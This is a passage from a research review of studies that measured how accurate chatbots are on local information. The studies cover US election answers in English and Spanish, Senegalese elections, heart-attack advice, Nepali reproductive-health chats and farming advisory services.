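*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026), a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, checked whether answers were right, which the studies of news and health sources did not do. In June 2026, the researchers collected 2,400 answers about elections in ten American states from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark, all with web search. Of these, 1,800 answered ordinary voters' questions, such as whether someone can vote by mail in Ohio. Analysts compared them with official information.

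The answers were accurate and complete 71% of the time in English and 55% in Spanish. Every model did worse in Spanish, but GPT-5.5 fell only from 89% to 82%, while Muse Spark fell from 61% to 38%. Outdated or wrong answers made up 12% of the total in English and 18% in Spanish.

This gap comes from language rather than locale, because each question named the state, the researchers set the location to that state, and the rules are the same for speakers of both languages. The models also cited similar kinds of sources in both languages. About 64% of the drop came from answers that were vague or left something out, such as a deadline or the option of a provisional ballot. Some literal translations also confused polling places with county election offices.

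The models may also search less often when the question is in Spanish. One in six of the Spanish answers had no sources, compared with about 3% of the English ones. Among answers to ordinary questions, those without sources were much worse. Only a third of them were complete, and in Spanish fewer than one in ten were. The other 600 answers responded to leading questions based on false or misleading claims.

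In both languages, models also gave answers that were about the right state but followed its old rules. When asked whether Pennsylvania tells voters about mistakes on a mail ballot, all six models answered, in at least one language, that a missing or incorrect date on the envelope could invalidate the vote, but a court had ruled in 2025 that it could not. For Arizona, all but Gemini gave the deadline for correcting a mismatched signature as five business days, although the rule for 2026 is five calendar days. De la Fuente and colleagues suspect that current information on Arizona is hard to find, because every model did fairly badly there. Scores for Ohio ranged from 30% to 83%, which suggests that the information was available and some models used it poorly.

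The researchers asked each question only once per model and language. They chose states where the rules had changed recently or were in dispute, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be for the country as a whole, but this choice shouldn't affect the comparison between the languages much.

Outdated local information was also a problem in Senegal. AfricTivistes' *Bots Do Lie* (2025) tested five chatbots in April 2025 on the parliamentary elections of November 2024. The pan-African group ran the test with Democracy Reporting International. According to AfricTivistes' *AI and Elections*, none of the chatbots took account of recent political developments, and some gave wrong answers with great confidence.

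### Has anyone measured harm to users?

None of these studies measured harm. Kerche and colleagues counted sources, as did Zha and Chang, so any harm to readers can only be inferred from citation patterns. De la Fuente and colleagues found answers that could cause someone to lose their vote, but they didn't follow any voters. In the Polish test, chatbots gave foreign emergency numbers, but they were answering messages written by researchers rather than by people who needed help.

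An older medical test also found dangerous answers, though it did not observe patients. According to the review *Applications of large language models in cardiovascular disease*, researchers asked Microsoft's Bing Chat what to do about a heart attack in three countries. The answers followed 7.3% of the guidelines' advice in India, 8.6% in Gambia and 16.8% in the United States, and some gave incorrect emergency numbers. The American answers were better, but all were so poor that location can explain only a small part of the problem.

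The best field evidence comes from a study in Nepal, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Responses to Sexual and Reproductive Health Queries* (Sharma, Khadka and colleagues, 2026), in which 9,035 people chatted with GPT-3.5 between October 2023 and February 2024. One version answered without retrieval, and the other retrieved text from 22 Nepali booklets, leaflets and training manuals. Health experts checked the answers to about 14,000 questions. They judged 62.1% of the answers accurate, but only 35.1% had none of the faults they looked for. Retrieving local documents did little to improve accuracy, which was about the same in both versions.

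Few of the faults were cultural. The experts had a category for answers that didn't fit Nepal, such as those recommending contraceptives not sold there. Sharma and colleagues report that 0.22% of responses fell into this category and that 74.0% were inadequate, meaning they left out something important. These can't be shares of all responses, because at most 26% could then have been free of faults. They are probably shares of the faults found, since the five percentages for this group of faults add up to exactly 100. Either way, advice that didn't fit Nepal was rare, perhaps a few dozen answers.

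This is evidence against cultural misalignment being the main danger in such services, but some of it may have been counted under other categories. For example, an answer that tells a woman to see a doctor without saying where in Nepal she can get an abortion would count as inadequate, not as culturally wrong. Language was a more visible problem, since about 11% of the questions were asked in Nepali but answered in English, and other answers mixed Nepali with English or Hindi.

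The experts flagged 98 answers as unsafe to follow. Sharma and colleagues did not track what users did afterwards, and most of the chats took place in supervised workshops. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date. When the researchers repeated 100 of the questions with GPT-4, the share of accurate answers rose from 26% to 50%.

Farming services show a similar lack of local detail. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory* (2026) reports that Farmer.Chat, an advice service, has handled over 1.5 million questions in four countries. The paper says that language models tend to give generic advice, such as "apply fertilizer appropriately", when a farmer needs to know the amount per hectare and the days to apply it.

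Farmers act on what chatbots tell them. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot that combined soil sensor readings with retrieved advice. In a trial lasting 15 days at each of two sites, farmers used it almost daily and based decisions on it, such as postponing irrigation or correcting the soil's acidity. Wrong advice could therefore damage a crop, although the trial is not evidence that it has.

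Developers of these services often can't tell how large the risk is. *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers* (2026) describes an initiative whose teams struggled to find out which models work best in low-resource languages, partly because many existing test sets contain errors. The initiative has begun writing its own set of farming questions with reliable answers.
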